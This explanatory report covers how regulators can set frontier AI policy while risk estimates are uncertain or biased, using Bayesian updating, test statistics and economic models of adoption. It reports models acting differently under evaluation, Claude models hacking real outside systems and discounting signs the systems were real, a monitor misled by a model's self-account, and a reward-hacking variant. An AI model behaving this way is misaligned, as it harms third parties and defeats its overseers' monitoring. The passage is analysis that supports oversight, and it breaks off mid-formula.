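# Setting frontier AI policy while the risk is still being learned and beliefs may be biased

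## What does it mean to make policy while still learning about a risk?

Frontier AI models are the most capable general-purpose AI systems of their day, and a handful of companies build them, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. Frontier AI policy covers the choices these companies and governments make about how fast to build the models, how to test them and on what terms to release them. Officials have long made comparable choices about drugs and nuclear reactors, but with AI they know unusually little about the size of the danger when they choose, and their choices affect what they learn about it later.

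Suppose a developer has just trained a model stronger than any on the market. It might let an amateur build a biological weapon, or it might be no more dangerous than the model it replaces. A regulator can allow the release, limit it (to vetted customers, say) or stop it, but has to decide on thin evidence. The European Commission has roughly these powers. It may ask a developer to reduce a risk, or to restrict, withdraw or recall a model, according to the official text of the EU's AI Act (AI Act Service Desk, *Article 93*). In the United States, a June 2026 executive order gives federal agencies a voluntary review of up to 30 days before release, according to TechTarget's *Trump AI order targets frontier model prerelease review*.

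Karnofsky (2024), in *Developing AI Risk Management With the Same Ambition and Urgency*, explains why the evidence is thin. American nuclear regulators quantify the chance of damage to a reactor core, and drug regulators require trials with health measures chosen in advance. For AI help with chemical or biological weapons, Karnofsky found no past incidents to study, no statistics for estimating frequency and no proven safety programme to copy. Firm answers may have to wait until clearly dangerous models exist. Because risk management could take decades to mature, Karnofsky doubts proposals to delay either AI development or regulation until it does. Some evidence has emerged since he wrote. AP's *Beyond Nvidia, Democrats set their sights on preventing AI’s worst harms* (2026) describes frontier models carrying out unauthorized cyberattacks, but a few such incidents aren't enough to estimate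 the frequency of catastrophes.

### Beliefs as odds

To weigh a danger against a benefit, a regulator needs at least a rough estimate of how likely the danger is. Here, µ is the probability that the model is dangerous. The value someone gives µ before seeing new evidence is the prior, and the value after taking that evidence into account is the posterior. Odds express the same belief as the probability that a claim is true divided by the probability that it is false, so a 10% chance of danger means odds of 1 to 9.

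Bayes' rule takes a person from prior to posterior, and in odds form it is a single multiplication:

new odds = old odds × likelihood ratio

The likelihood ratio is the probability of seeing the evidence if the model is dangerous, divided by the probability of seeing it if the model is safe. The tutorial *Introduction to Bayes rule odds form* explains the rule with sick and healthy patients who take a medical test, and a safety test works the same way. Suppose a test flags 80% of dangerous models and 20% of safe ones, and the odds that a model is dangerous start at 1 to 9, a probability of 10%. A flag has a likelihood ratio of 4, which raises the odds to 4 to 9, or about 31%. A pass has a ratio of one quarter, which lowers the probability from 10% to just under 3%. If the test flagged 80% of both kinds, the ratio would be 1, and even a flag would leave the probability at 10%.

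A policy rule states what a regulator or developer will do given what it observes or believes. "Stop any model that the test flags" is a policy rule. So are the if-then commitments that Karnofsky discusses, in which a company promises certain safeguards if its model turns out to have certain capabilities. He compares them to the rough first version of a product, which a company releases early and expects to revise.

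### The simplest rule

Suppose each unit of use brings a benefit b whether or not the model is dangerous, and also does damage d if it is. The expected net gain per unit is b − µd, so the regulator should allow use when µ is below b/d and stop it otherwise. With b = 1 and d = 4, the cut-off is 25%, or odds of 1 to 3. At the prior of 10%, the model in the testing example has an expected gain of 0.6 per unit, so the regulator should allow its use. After a flag raises µ to 31%, the expected gain is about −0.23 and the regulator should stop it.

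Laws also contain cut-offs, usually in words. The Commission may request mitigation once an evaluation has raised "serious and substantiated concern" of a systemic risk, which is a threshold on belief without a number.

The damage matters as much as the probability. At d = 100 the cut-off falls to 1%, so two officials who agree on µ can still disagree about the release because they have different disasters in mind. The rule also subtracts damage from benefit at a fixed rate. Acemoglu and Lensman (2024), in *Regulating Transformative Technologies*, make the same simplification in a much richer economic model and acknowledge that it may not hold when the damage is human extinction.

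Under this rule, the regulator never chooses the middle option of limiting use, because every unit of use has the same expected value. Limits make sense when uses differ. In Acemoglu and Lensman's model, a new technology can spread through many sectors, some of which would suffer more than others in a disaster. A planner acting for society adopts it only in sectors where the potential damage is below a threshold, and raises that threshold as a disaster looks less likely. In the small example, with µ = 10%, the regulator would allow a use with d = 4 but not one with d = 20, whose cut-off is 5%.

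### What the cut-off leaves out

The ratio b/d doesn't account for time, but evidence keeps arriving after the decision. *Technology Speed Limits* (Koh and Sanguanmoo, 2026) distinguishes learning by waiting, which happens as time passes regardless of the scale of use, from learning by doing, which happens only when somebody develops or uses the technology. At µ = 30%, the cut-off rule stops the model. If evidence comes with time, the regulator can reconsider next year. If it comes only from use, the ban also stops the evidence, so µ stays at 30% and a small trial might be worth its expected loss.

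The prospect of better evidence later is a reason to delay a release only if the release is irreversible, meaning that it can't be undone once it proves harmful. At µ = 20%, if the regulator could withdraw the model as soon as a bad result came in, it might as well allow the release today and collect the benefit in the meantime. A company can switch off a model that runs on its own servers, but it can't recall one that thousands of people have downloaded. When a release can't be undone, keeping the choice open has a value of its own, which economists call option value.

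Acemoglu and Lensman put irreversibility into a formula that keeps the shape of b/d. In their model a dangerous technology does no damage until a disaster strikes, at a rate λ, and each sector then has a probability η of being unable to switch back. (Their example is language models in secondary schools, which might prove impossible to remove even after it was clear that they harmed learning.) The planner should use the technology in a sector when

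µ < current gain ÷ (λ × η × loss from being stuck)

Halving η doubles the cut-off. As η approaches zero, almost any µ becomes acceptable, because users would drop the technology as soon as the disaster became apparent. That conclusion fits harms that build up over years much better than a catastrophe that does its damage all at once, because after such a catastrophe there would be nothing left to switch back to.

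A regulator also has to account for people who act on their own beliefs and interests. If a developer expects to bear only half of any damage, its d falls from 4 to 2 and its cut-off rises from 25% to 50%. At any µ between those cut-offs, it will want to release a model that society would be better off without. Acemoglu and Lensman derive the general result that firms adopt too fast when they count only part of the social damage. Different beliefs can also lead to disagreement. A developer who puts µ at 10% will want to release the model and a regulator who puts it at 30% will not, even if both count all the damage.

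The regulator's belief, µ, may also be wrong. Suppose 40% of models that look like this one are dangerous, but the regulator believes 20% are. It allows them, expecting to gain 0.2 per unit, and loses 0.6 on average. A regulator that believes 30% when the truth is 10% makes the opposite mistake, banning the models and giving up an expected gain of 0.6 per unit. Under this rule, a mistaken belief does harm only if it falls on the wrong side of the cut-off. An official who puts a 20% risk at 5% still makes the right call, so a large error far from the cut-off can matter less than a small one near it.

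### Full knowledge, learning and bias

Economists often rule out a wrong µ by assuming rational expectations, which means that people forecast with the true model of the situation and so are right on average. Moll (2024), in *The Trouble with Rational Expectations in Heterogeneous Agent Models*, traces the idea to a 1961 paper by John Muth, in which people's subjective probabilities match those the theory implies. A regulator with rational expectations does not know whether a particular AI model is dangerous, but it knows the true share of such models that are, say one in ten. Acemoglu and Lensman make this assumption explicitly, so society in their model starts with the true probability of disaster and updates it by Bayes' rule.

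This assumption is demanding because, as George Evans and Seppo Honkapohja point out in their dictionary entry *learning in macroeconomics*, it credits people with knowing more than economists, who have to estimate how the economy works from data. Moll gives the example of a household choosing a mortgage. In some standard models, it would have to forecast the distribution of wealth across the whole economy to forecast interest rates. Moll's argument is about prices, and he does not extend it to AI. Still, Karnofsky's list of missing data suggests that a regulator of frontier AI is at least as far from knowing how the risk works as Moll's household is from knowing how the economy works.

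In adaptive learning, people forecast by re-estimating from past data, as an econometrician would, and aren't assumed to know the true model. A developer learns adaptively when it fits a trend line to the hacking scores of its past models, prepares safeguards for the score the line predicts, and refits the line after each new model. Evans and Honkapohja report that in many economic models, such estimates converge to rational expectations under certain conditions. If the forecasting equation has the wrong form, the estimates can settle somewhere else.

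"Learning" can describe two different situations. In Acemoglu and Lensman's model, society is finding out whether a disaster will happen, but it knows from the start how likely one is and how quickly it would arrive. An adaptive learner is still working out those probabilities. Policy advice derived from the model may or may not suit an adaptive learner.

Persistent bias is a forecast error that stays in the same direction over time and that ordinary updating does not remove. A forecaster has this bias if they predict every year that AI will reach the next level of skill two years later than it does, and never correct for their past misses. An adaptive learner may also miss in one direction for a while, such as after progress suddenly speeds up, but each new estimate tends to reduce the error.

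### Biased priors and biased reading

A bias can lie in the starting belief or in the way a person reads evidence. Suppose only the starting belief is biased. A well-calibrated regulator starts at the right prior odds of 1 to 4 (20%), and an optimistic one starts at 1 to 16 (about 6%). Both see the same flagged tests, each with a likelihood ratio of 4, and both apply Bayes' rule correctly. After one flag, the well-calibrated regulator is at 50% and stops the model, while the optimist is at 20% and allows it. After a second independent flag, the optimist reaches 50% and stops it too. The optimist's odds are always a quarter of what they should be, but the practical effect is a delay of one test. That delay is tolerable when evidence is plentiful, but if a risk comes with one warning or none, the optimist may not get enough evidence to correct the bias in time.

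Suppose a regulator starts from the right prior but dismisses every flag as a fault in the test. It treats a likelihood ratio of 4 as a ratio of 1. Its estimate stays at 20% however many flags come in, so more evidence does not correct this kind of bias.

Real misreading of evidence is less extreme. In *Overinference from Weak Signals and Underinference from Strong Signals*, Augenblick, Lazarus and Thaler (2021) gave 500 people a question with two equally likely answers and a single clue, whose reliability varied across 16 levels. People made too much of clues that were right less than 60% of the time, treating the weakest as about twice as strong as they were, and too little of clues that were right more than two thirds of the time. Practice reduced both errors. The same pattern appeared where real money was at stake, in more than 5 million sports-betting transactions and 4 million daily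 prices of stock-index options.

The curve they fitted to the experiment gives a sense of how large the bias could be, though they do not apply it to AI. Someone who follows the curve treats a likelihood ratio of 10 as a little over 5. From a prior of 5%, evidence this strong should raise µ to about 34%, well past the cut-off. The average participant, if they otherwise applied Bayes' rule correctly, would reach only about 22% and allow the model.

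This habit distorts good and bad news alike, so it doesn't inherently favour optimism or pessimism. But it could make people complacent about AI because of how the evidence arrives. Each uneventful week is weak evidence of safety, which people would overrate, while a serious warning is strong evidence of danger, which they would underrate. However, the participants also gave too little weight to the number of clues, so a long run of quiet weeks might reassure people less than it should. Which effect would be stronger is an open question.

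### Whose beliefs matter

The regulator's µ determines which rule it writes. The developer's µ determines what it builds and how hard it looks for trouble before release, and the developer usually knows the model best. In 2025 Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, put the chance of AI's future going "really, really badly" at 1 in 4, according to AP. He was speaking of AI's whole future, not of one release, and the figure matches the cut-off in the small example only by coincidence. Anthropic has kept building, but this doesn't show that Amodei doubts the figure. A developer can hold µ at 25% and continue if it gains a lot from release, bears little of the damage or expects rivals to press on regardless. A regulator therefore cannot infer what a developer believes from its releases alone.

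The public and investors are the third party. Voters' beliefs affect how long a rule survives, and investors' beliefs affect how much money goes into the next model. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) cites an NBC exit poll from the November 2026 midterm elections in which more than half of voters said that AI and data centers had weighed heavily on their choice of candidate.

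Each party also has to guess what the others will do. In mid-September 2026, *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026) relayed a Reuters report that US senators were drafting a power to block the release of models judged unsafe. By 29 September the talks had stalled, according to *Bipartisan AI safety talks stall out in Senate* (Everett and Gold, 2026). A developer planning a winter release had to revise its forecast of the law within about two weeks. A developer that still expected the government to gain this power in 2027 had a reason to release before then, so the prospect of a rule meant to slow risky releases could speed up some of them.

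## How much can tests and quiet periods reveal about a rare catastrophe?

Bayes' rule updates beliefs using evidence, but there is very little evidence about the worst harms from AI. Because no such catastrophe has happened, regulators and developers rely on tests before release and the record of uneventful use afterwards.

### Why the evidence is thin

The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), a review written with guidance from more than 100 experts, finds robust evidence of some AI harms, such as those from AI-generated media. For risks that depend on future capabilities, researchers have to rely on modelling, laboratory studies and theory. Developers also keep much of what they know about their own models private.

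Developers release new models while people are still studying the old ones. Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, a model with unusual hacking skill, on 7 April 2026. By June, when Epoch AI's *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) reviewed the public evidence on it, Anthropic had released a somewhat stronger successor, Mythos 5. The reviewers expected their conclusions to hold for Mythos 5 too, but most of their data came from Mythos Preview.

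Tests may also differ from real use. Bengio and colleagues describe an "evaluation gap", meaning that results before release do not reliably predict how useful or risky a model will be afterwards. In one study they cite, language models tuned to sound warm became 10 to 30 percentage points more likely to make errors such as endorsing conspiracy theories or giving unsafe medical advice. They still scored about as well on standard benchmarks as more reliable models. Models now distinguish tests from real use more often than before, so a dangerous ability could go unnoticed until after release.

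### The evidence dilemma

Policymakers face what Bengio and colleagues call an "evidence dilemma" because AI capabilities change quickly, while evidence about their risks emerges slowly and is hard to assess. A government that acts early may entrench ineffective or harmful rules, but waiting for conclusive data may leave society exposed. Their report recommends no particular policy.

Some researchers put more weight on the danger of acting early. In *A Path for Science- and Evidence-based AI Policy*, Bommasani, Arora and colleagues (2024) argue that the evidence of risk should meet a "high evidentiary standard" before governments adopt "highly committal" policy, because major legislation passed without a clear understanding of the risk could do more harm than good. They also want studies to measure marginal risk, the danger a model adds beyond that of existing tools such as search engines.

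*Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* (Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell, 2025) replies that too high a standard of evidence leads governments to neglect whole classes of risk. Researchers produce more evidence about harms that are easy to measure or that have happened before, and companies choose what to disclose. After Microsoft's Bing Chat threatened some users in 2023, the company patched the problem but never published a report on its causes. The paper concludes that regulation should first bring such information to light, and that postponing transparency rules for lack of evidence makes the evidence harder to get.

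The two camps are closer than this exchange suggests. Bommasani and colleagues also call for more transparency, monitoring after release and an early-warning system. They apply their high standard only to policies that commit a government to a great deal, and a duty to report incidents commits it to much less than a ban does. The dispute is over strong measures against harms that nobody has yet observed. In 2024 California's governor, Gavin Newsom, vetoed an AI safety bill, SB 1047, and Casper and colleagues count the veto among the decisions that depended on the lack of observed harm. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025) takes a broader view of evidence, which includes simulations, adversarial testing and historical experience as well as observed harms.

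For a harm with damage of 100, the simple rule's cut-off is only 1%, so a standard that requires the danger to be probable would be far too strict. Rules have drawbacks too, and a bad law may be hard to repeal. Counting those drawbacks raises the cut-off, but they would have to be very large to raise it from 1% to anywhere near 50%.

A more basic objection is that µ is meaningless here. The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, quoted by Casper and colleagues, argue that the probability of a disaster from highly general AI cannot be meaningfully estimated without past data to calibrate predictions. They are right that any such estimate is partly a judgement. But a regulator that allows a release is acting as if µ were below the cut-off, even if it never estimates µ.

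### What a clean record rules out

Suppose a model fails with probability p each time someone uses it, and testers run n independent trials without seeing a failure. The probability of such a clean run is (1 − p)ⁿ. The usual 95% upper bound on p is the failure rate at which a clean run would have had only a 5% chance of happening:

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05

Taking logarithms gives n × ln(1 − p) ≈ −3. For small p, ln(1 − p) is close to −p, so the bound is about 3/n. Statisticians call this the rule of three. After 1,000 trials without a failure, a failure rate of 0.3% still can't be ruled out, and at that rate a million uses would produce about 3,000 failures. Lowering the bound to one failure in a million uses would take about 3 million trials without a failure.

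The 0.3% bound is the highest rate that the trials leave plausible. It is not an estimate of the true rate, which may be zero.

For quiet periods, each year is a trial, and there have been very few. ChatGPT came out in late 2022, so there have been about four years of mass use without a catastrophe. The 3/n shortcut is too crude for such a small n, but the exact equation gives an upper bound of 53% a year. Hardly anyone thinks the risk is that high, but their confidence has to come from something other than the quiet years. Casper and colleagues give the example of the space shuttle Challenger, which flew nine successful missions before exploding on its tenth in 1986. Engineers neglected safety warnings partly because of the earlier successes. By the same equation, nine successful flights are consistent with a failure rate of up to 28% per flight.

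Bayes' rule gives a similar answer. Suppose the probability µ that today's models are dangerous is 10%, and that dangerous models would cause a disaster in 2% of years. A quiet year has a likelihood ratio of 0.98, so ten quiet years lower µ only from 10% to 8.3%. If dangerous models would cause a disaster in half of years, ten quiet years would lower µ to about 0.01%. How much we can learn from a quiet period therefore depends on how soon dangerous models would cause a disaster, and we learn even less if the harm appears only after a delay.

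The same reasoning applies to an argument that Epoch AI reports from sceptics of Mythos Preview. They pointed out that OpenAI's GPT-5.5 matched it on a range of hacking benchmarks, and that no cyber catastrophe followed the launch of GPT-5.5. That should lower µ a little, but would lower it a lot only if a dangerous model would very probably have caused a visible disaster within weeks.

The rule of three also relies on conditions that AI tests often fail to meet:

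- **Independence.** If 1,000 trials are really 100 tasks run ten times each, and the model does much the same thing each time, the effective n is closer to 100 and the bound closer to 3%.
- **Detection.** If the testers notice only half of all failures, the bound doubles.
- **Resemblance to real use.** Trials with cooperative users say little about what happens when someone is trying to break the safeguards.

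### Repeated tests and shared blind spots

Running several different tests can reveal more than running one. If a model has a 10% chance of being dangerous, the odds of danger are 1:9. With a test that catches 80% of dangerous models and always passes safe ones, a clean result is five times as likely from a safe model as from a dangerous one. One clean result therefore lowers the odds of danger to 1:45, a probability of about 2.2%. Clean results from three independent tests of the same accuracy lower the odds to 1:1,125, or about 0.09%.

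That result depends mostly on the assumption that the tests fail independently. Suppose one dangerous model in ten passes every test, perhaps because it behaves well whenever it detects an evaluation. To keep the average catch rate at 80%, each test must now catch about 89% of the rest. The chance that a dangerous model passes all three tests is then about 10.1%, of which 10% comes from the undetectable models and 0.1% from detectable ones that all three tests miss. The probability of danger after three clean tests is about 1.1%, twelve times higher than under independence.

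| Clean tests | µ if the tests are independent | µ if one dangerous model in ten is invisible to all |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10% | 10% |
| 1 | 2.2% | 2.2% |
| 2 | 0.44% | 1.2% |
| 3 | 0.09% | 1.1% |
| 10 | 0.000001% | 1.1% |

After three tests, more testing of the same kind achieves almost nothing, because nearly all the remaining risk comes from dangerous models that such tests cannot detect. With damage of 100 and a cut-off of 1%, a regulator who assumes the tests are independent would allow the model after two clean tests, but one who knows about the blind spot would not allow it on these tests alone, however many it passed.

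The two columns are identical after one test, so the catch rate of a single test can't reveal a blind spot. Testers have to find out whether different tests miss the same models, for instance by building models known to be bad. Anthropic did something similar in work published in September 2026, which simulated an attack on the AI company Hugging Face. None of its eight production models carried out the attack, but a variant deliberately trained to exploit flaws in its training tasks did so in 38% of runs. A model like that variant would pass one run 62% of the time, but ten independent runs less than 1% of the time. The clean results are therefore good evidence against that type of misbehaviour, but weaker evidence about a model that has gone wrong in some way nobody thought to build.

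### Four incidents and a revised reading

The simulation was part of an assessment of four incidents in which Claude models broke into other organisations' computer systems. In each, Anthropic had set a model a hacking exercise with a fictional target and told it that it had no internet access, but a configuration error had left the connection open. In the most serious case, Mythos 5 uploaded a malicious software package to a public repository. Fifteen outside systems installed it, and the model used credentials leaked by one of them to enter a security company's database.

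Anthropic's count of these incidents rose as it searched further. In July 2026, it reported three after reviewing 141,006 evaluation runs. In August, its staff found a fourth, dating from January, among runs with internet access that the first search had missed. Anthropic then searched about 481 million transcripts and found nothing else as severe. Applying the rule of three to all 481 million would give a far too low failure rate, because only about 2% of the transcripts were flagged for signs of internet access, and far fewer can have combined a hacking task with an open connection. The failures were also not independent, since four of the seven runs that went wrong involved the same model attacking the same company in the same exercise.

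Anthropic also changed its interpretation of the incidents. In July, it described them as closer to operational failures, because the models often wrote in their reasoning that they were in a simulation. By September, it had concluded that the models tended to discount signs that their surroundings were real. Researchers showed separate copies of Mythos 5 the outputs from the incident one at a time, and the copies judged that 79% came from real systems. During the incident, the model had clearly acknowledged signs that its surroundings were real in only about 1% of its steps.

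If a model attacks a real company only because it doesn't realize the company is real, it should stop when it finds out, and fixing the test environment would solve most of the problem. Anthropic tested this by replaying the moment just before Mythos 5 committed to the upload, adding clues that the internet was real. The share of replays in which the model wrote that its target might be real rose from about 11% to 88%, but it went ahead about 45% of the time with or without the clues. Only an unambiguous statement that the system was live stopped it from taking the original route.

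Anthropic's pre-release tests gave no warning of misbehaviour this severe. Anthropic had never tried an exercise that mixed signs of simulation with signs of reality and had no permitted solution. The tests also gave little help in choosing between two versions of Mythos 5, only one of which had been trained to accept failure when a task was impossible. The version without that training did slightly worse on alignment tests, but the gap was within the normal variation between runs, and staff found that version more usable. Anthropic released it and now thinks that dropping the training was a mistake. A gap that small would have been unsurprising whether or not the training mattered, so its likelihood ratio was close to 1.

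The company also found a shared blind spot of the sort in the table. A monitor is not an independent check on a model if it depends on the model's account of itself. One of the company's monitoring systems, which reads transcripts after the fact, would probably have missed the Mythos 5 incident because it relied on the model's claim that everything was simulated. It flagged about 1% of the model's actions, but about 50% when researchers removed the model's reasoning and left only the record of what it did.

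Newer models did better in a simulated version of the exercise, but how much better is unclear. Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action in 82% of runs, against 33% for its successor, Mythos 5.1. In every harmful run, the newer model's output had correctly identified the exercise as a simulation. The 33% could indicate a risk in real use, or it could reflect the model's recognition of the test, and Anthropic does not claim to know which. Anthropic was also assessing its own products, and it has signed an agreement with METR, an independent evaluation group, for a separate investigation.

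### Measuring a capability

Tests of what a model can do are more reliable than tests of what it will do. Epoch AI combined about fifteen hacking benchmarks, most of which measure skill at exploiting known software flaws, and estimated that Mythos Preview was about 7 months ahead of the trend since early 2025. The 90% interval is wide, at 3 to 13 months, but all of it is ahead of the trend.

Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 both scored near the maximum on several of the benchmarks first used to compare them. Such a test barely distinguishes the two models, much like a test that flags safe and dangerous models equally often. Some of the comparisons had also used an early version of Mythos Preview that was weaker than the one Anthropic gave to its partners. The gap between the models became clear only after testers ran the later version and researchers released harder benchmarks. *Our evaluation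 of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities*, from the UK government's AI Security Institute, describes how the institute has built progressively harder tests since 2023 to keep up with the models.

Epoch AI was less sure about the ability to find new flaws. Among 21 notable organisations, the number of serious flaws recorded in May 2026 was 262% above the 2025 baseline. But Anthropic had also provided up to $100 million of free usage for the search, and earlier models might have found many of the same flaws with that much usage. The rise is therefore weak evidence of better detection, because heavy spending would have produced a rise anyway. In curl, a heavily audited piece of software that other AI tools had already checked, Mythos Preview found one minor flaw and raised four false alarms.

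A high test score also does not mean that a disaster will follow. As Quinn reported for the news site DIGIT, the institute's tests could not establish whether Mythos Preview could attack well-defended systems. To estimate µ, a regulator also has to guess how good real defences are, who would get access to the model and what they would try to do with it.

### Estimating risk continually

In the approaches described so far, a tester checks a model at a few moments and then draws a conclusion. In *CENTRY*, Banerjee and Raju (2026) propose estimating risk continually while an AI system is in use. They define risk as expected harm, the probability of each outcome multiplied by its harm, added up over all outcomes. Expected harm can't be observed directly, so their method infers hidden risk levels from the AI's behaviour.

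The system uses a statistical model to predict how the AI and its surroundings will interact, and treats a gap between prediction and observation as a surprise. It then infers which hidden risk levels could explain the surprise, updates its risk estimates and makes a new prediction. It keeps separate estimates for risk from the data, the hardware and the AI model, each starting from a prior based on a rating of that component. If an estimate gets too high, the system can restrict the use of that component. This would at least deal with the problem of changing models, since the estimates would change as the AI did.

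The proposal rests on some strong assumptions. It treats total risk as roughly the sum of the three parts. Banerjee and Raju call this an operational device and don't claim that the parts are causally independent. They accept that behaviour alone may not reveal how much each part contributes. The basic version also has no separate terms for human oversight, outside tools or interactions among several AI systems. They prove several guarantees, including limits on false alarms and detection delays, but each holds only under its own stated assumptions.

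For rare catastrophes, the hardest assumption to satisfy is that risk leaves traces in ordinary behaviour. A harm of size 1 that occurs in 10% of uses and a harm of size 100,000 that occurs in one use in a million both have an expected harm of 0.1 per use. After 1,000 uses, the common harm will have occurred about 100 times, but there is a 99.9% chance that the rare one will not have occurred. Unless the model's everyday behaviour gives some warning of the rare harm, the estimate of its risk will still be close to the prior.

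## Should deployment wait until more is known?

Delaying a model's release until more is known about its risks means losing the benefits it would have brought in the meantime. Whether the delay is worthwhile depends on whether a release can be reversed and whether people could learn about the risks without it. Economists who have modelled AI deployment disagree mainly about the second point.

### What an open choice is worth

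Suppose the small example, with a benefit of 1 and damage of 4, has a second period that counts for 0.9 as much as the first. The probability of danger is 20%, a release is irreversible, and by the second period everyone will know whether the model is dangerous, even if nobody has used it.

Releasing now brings an expected gain of 0.2 in each period, for a total of 0.2 + 0.9 × 0.2 = 0.38. Waiting brings nothing in the first period. In the second, the regulator releases the model only if it is safe, so waiting is worth 0.9 × 0.8 = 0.72. The regulator gives up 0.2 today to avoid a 20% chance of being stuck with a net loss of 3 in the second period. Avoiding that loss is worth 0.9 × 0.2 × 3 = 0.54, which is the option value of waiting.

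If the regulator could withdraw the model, releasing it now would be worth 0.92, made up of 0.2 in the first period and 0.72 in the second.

Waiting is also less attractive if it may not settle the question. Let p be the chance that a danger, if there is one, comes to light during the wait. The regulator should wait for an irreversible release if

δ × p × µ × (d − b) > b − µd

where δ is the discount factor, here 0.9. The left side is the loss that waiting can be expected to avoid, and the right side is today's gain. In the example, 0.54p has to exceed 0.2, so the wait pays only if p is above 37%.

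Option value rises as the possible outcomes become more extreme. Suppose the probability of danger is 10% instead of 20%, but the damage is 8 instead of 4. Immediate release is still worth 0.38, while waiting for a full answer is now worth 0.81 instead of 0.72. Tewari (2026), in *Pilot Early, Commit Late*, proves a general version of this for a company choosing whether to deploy an AI system, run a limited pilot or wait. More uncertainty about future technology raises the value of piloting and waiting, because a company that has not yet committed can avoid the bad outcomes. It does not change the value of deploying now, which depends only on the average outcome. Tewari, who works at a venture capital firm, models the company's profits, not harm to the public. The argument applies to rare catastrophes only if waiting reveals the danger, and a year without a catastrophe is very little evidence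 about the rarest ones.

### If evidence comes with time

Acemoglu and Lensman assume learning by waiting. In their model, a disaster either lies ahead or it doesn't. If it does, it arrives at a constant rate λ, and each quiet moment lowers society's belief µ that it is coming:

dµ/dt = −λµ(1 − µ)

This is Bayes' rule in continuous time. After t quiet years, the odds of a disaster are e^(−λt) times the initial odds. The factor µ(1 − µ) makes learning fastest when µ is near 50% and slow when people are almost sure.

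The planner's condition for adopting the technology, which the first section gave in condensed form, reads in full:

αN − O > µλη × [ O/(ρ − g_O) + (d − α)N/(ρ − g_N) ]

- **The gain from switching.** N and O measure the quality of the new and old technologies, and α measures how well the new one suits a given sector. The left side is therefore the extra output from switching now.
- **The chance of getting stuck.** µλ is the rate at which society expects a disaster, and η is again the probability of being unable to switch back.
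- **The output lost.** A stuck sector never gets back the output of the old technology, which would have grown at the rate g_O. Dividing by ρ − g_O, where ρ is the discount rate, adds up that output over all future years.
- **The lasting damage.** After a disaster, each unit of the new technology does damage d and still produces α. The net damage grows at the rate g_N, because a more capable technology does more harm when people misuse it.

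Over time µ falls and the new technology pulls ahead of the old one, so every sector eventually passes the test, starting with the least dangerous.

Acemoglu and Lensman put numbers on this. They start µ at 20%, double the median estimate of existential risk in a survey of AI experts, because they want to include lesser disasters. If a disaster is coming, it takes 20 years to arrive on average (λ = 0.05), and half the sectors using the technology then can't switch back. Damage ranges from one to five times a sector's output. The old technology grows at 2% a year and the discount rate is 4%. The new technology starts level with the old one and grows at either 2.6% or 3.8%. They find that full adoption should take about 40 years with the slower growth and almost 60 with the faster. Their formula gives the following path, provided no disaster occurs:

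| Quiet years | µ | Sectors using it, 2.6% growth | Sectors using it, 3.8% growth |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 20% | 0% | 0% |
| 10 | 13% | 0% | under 1% |
| 20 | 8% | 3% | 5% |
| 30 | 5% | 29% | 14% |
| 40 | 3% | 78% | 30% |
| 50 | 2% | 100% | 58% |
| 60 | 1% | 100% | 100% |

Adoption speeds up late because expected damage is proportional to µ. Halving µ roughly doubles the damage the planner can tolerate, whether µ falls from 20% to 10% or from 4% to 2%.

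The length of the wait depends heavily on the assumed speed of learning. If a disaster would arrive after two years on average instead of 20, the same formula gives full adoption in under 12 years in the slower-growth case. The figures of 40 and 60 years therefore illustrate how the model works and are not estimates for AI.

#### Why faster growth can mean slower adoption

Adoption of the faster-growing technology starts in about year 9, compared with year 18 for the slower one, but by year 22 the slower one is in wider use. Acemoglu and Lensman give two reasons. First, damage grows along with capability, so a sector stuck with a fast-growing technology faces a much larger loss. At a discount rate of 4%, a stream of damage growing at 2.6% a year is worth about 71 times its current annual level, and one growing at 3.8% is worth 500 times. Second, when growth is fast, a short delay forgoes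 relatively little, because most of the benefit lies far in the future and society can still get it by switching a few years later.

Both reasons depend on the damage being large. In sectors where damage is smaller than the output of the new technology, faster growth instead justifies wider use in the model. The comparison is also sensitive to the discount rate, because 3.8% is so close to 4%. At a discount rate of 5%, the formula gives full adoption after about 32 years with the faster growth and 36 with the slower, reversing the order. Faster progress can be a reason for more caution, but the model does not show that it generally is.

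Tewari reaches a similar result with a different argument. A company that installs an AI system today may have to pay to install it again to get all of the later improvements. The faster the technology improves, the more the company may gain by waiting, even if nobody expects a disaster.

#### Why firms move too early, and what corrects it

Acemoglu and Lensman illustrate how far ahead of the best path firms move when they count only part of the damage. They assume each firm counts the square root of the damage it would do to society, so a firm that would do damage of 4 acts as if it would do 2. By their formula, firms then reach full adoption in about 31 years with the slower growth, compared with 43 on the best path, and in about 40 years with the faster growth, compared with 59.

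Firms may also adopt AI in the wrong order. Acemoglu and Lensman give the example of AI disinformation on social media, which could be disastrous for democracy but profitable for the platforms. Platforms might therefore be among the first to adopt AI, even though they should be among the last.

A tax on use can correct both problems if the government sets it separately for each sector. The right tax equals the expected damage that the firm ignores. It falls as quiet years lower µ and rises as the technology becomes more capable, so it eventually disappears only if λ is greater than g_N. Setting it requires detailed knowledge of the damage in every sector. Setting a single rate for all sectors requires less information, but that rate can only affect when sectors adopt the technology, not the order in which they do so.

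The alternative is what Acemoglu and Lensman call a regulatory sandbox. Sectors below a certain level of potential damage may use the technology freely, and the rest have to wait until a set date. A sandbox can hold back the social media platform even if its plans are very profitable. There is always some sandbox that improves on leaving firms alone, and combining one with a uniform tax generally works better than using either alone, though the combination may still fall short of the ideal.

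#### Where the evidence would come from

With the slower growth, µ falls from 20% to 9% during the first 18 years, when no sector uses the technology. Acemoglu and Lensman assume that signs of a disaster would appear just as quickly if no one used it. They defend this as a simplification, arguing that people can gradually recognise many misuses before a technology spreads widely. They acknowledge that society might learn something from early use, which could justify experiments in a few sectors, but they leave that case to future work.

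### If evidence comes only from use

*How Learning About Harms Impacts the Optimal Rate of Artificial Intelligence Adoption* (Gans, 2024) models the opposite case, in which society learns whether a technology is dangerous by using it. The model has two periods. In the first, the regulator chooses a scale of use x between 0 (none) and 1 (full). If the technology is dangerous, the regulator finds out with probability x, so no use provides no evidence and full use shows for certain whether the technology is dangerous.

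#### When use is reversible

Full use in the first period brings an expected b − µd. With probability 1 − µ the technology turns out to be safe and brings b again in the second period. Otherwise the regulator withdraws it and gets nothing. The total is

b − µd + δ(1 − µ)b

which is positive as long as

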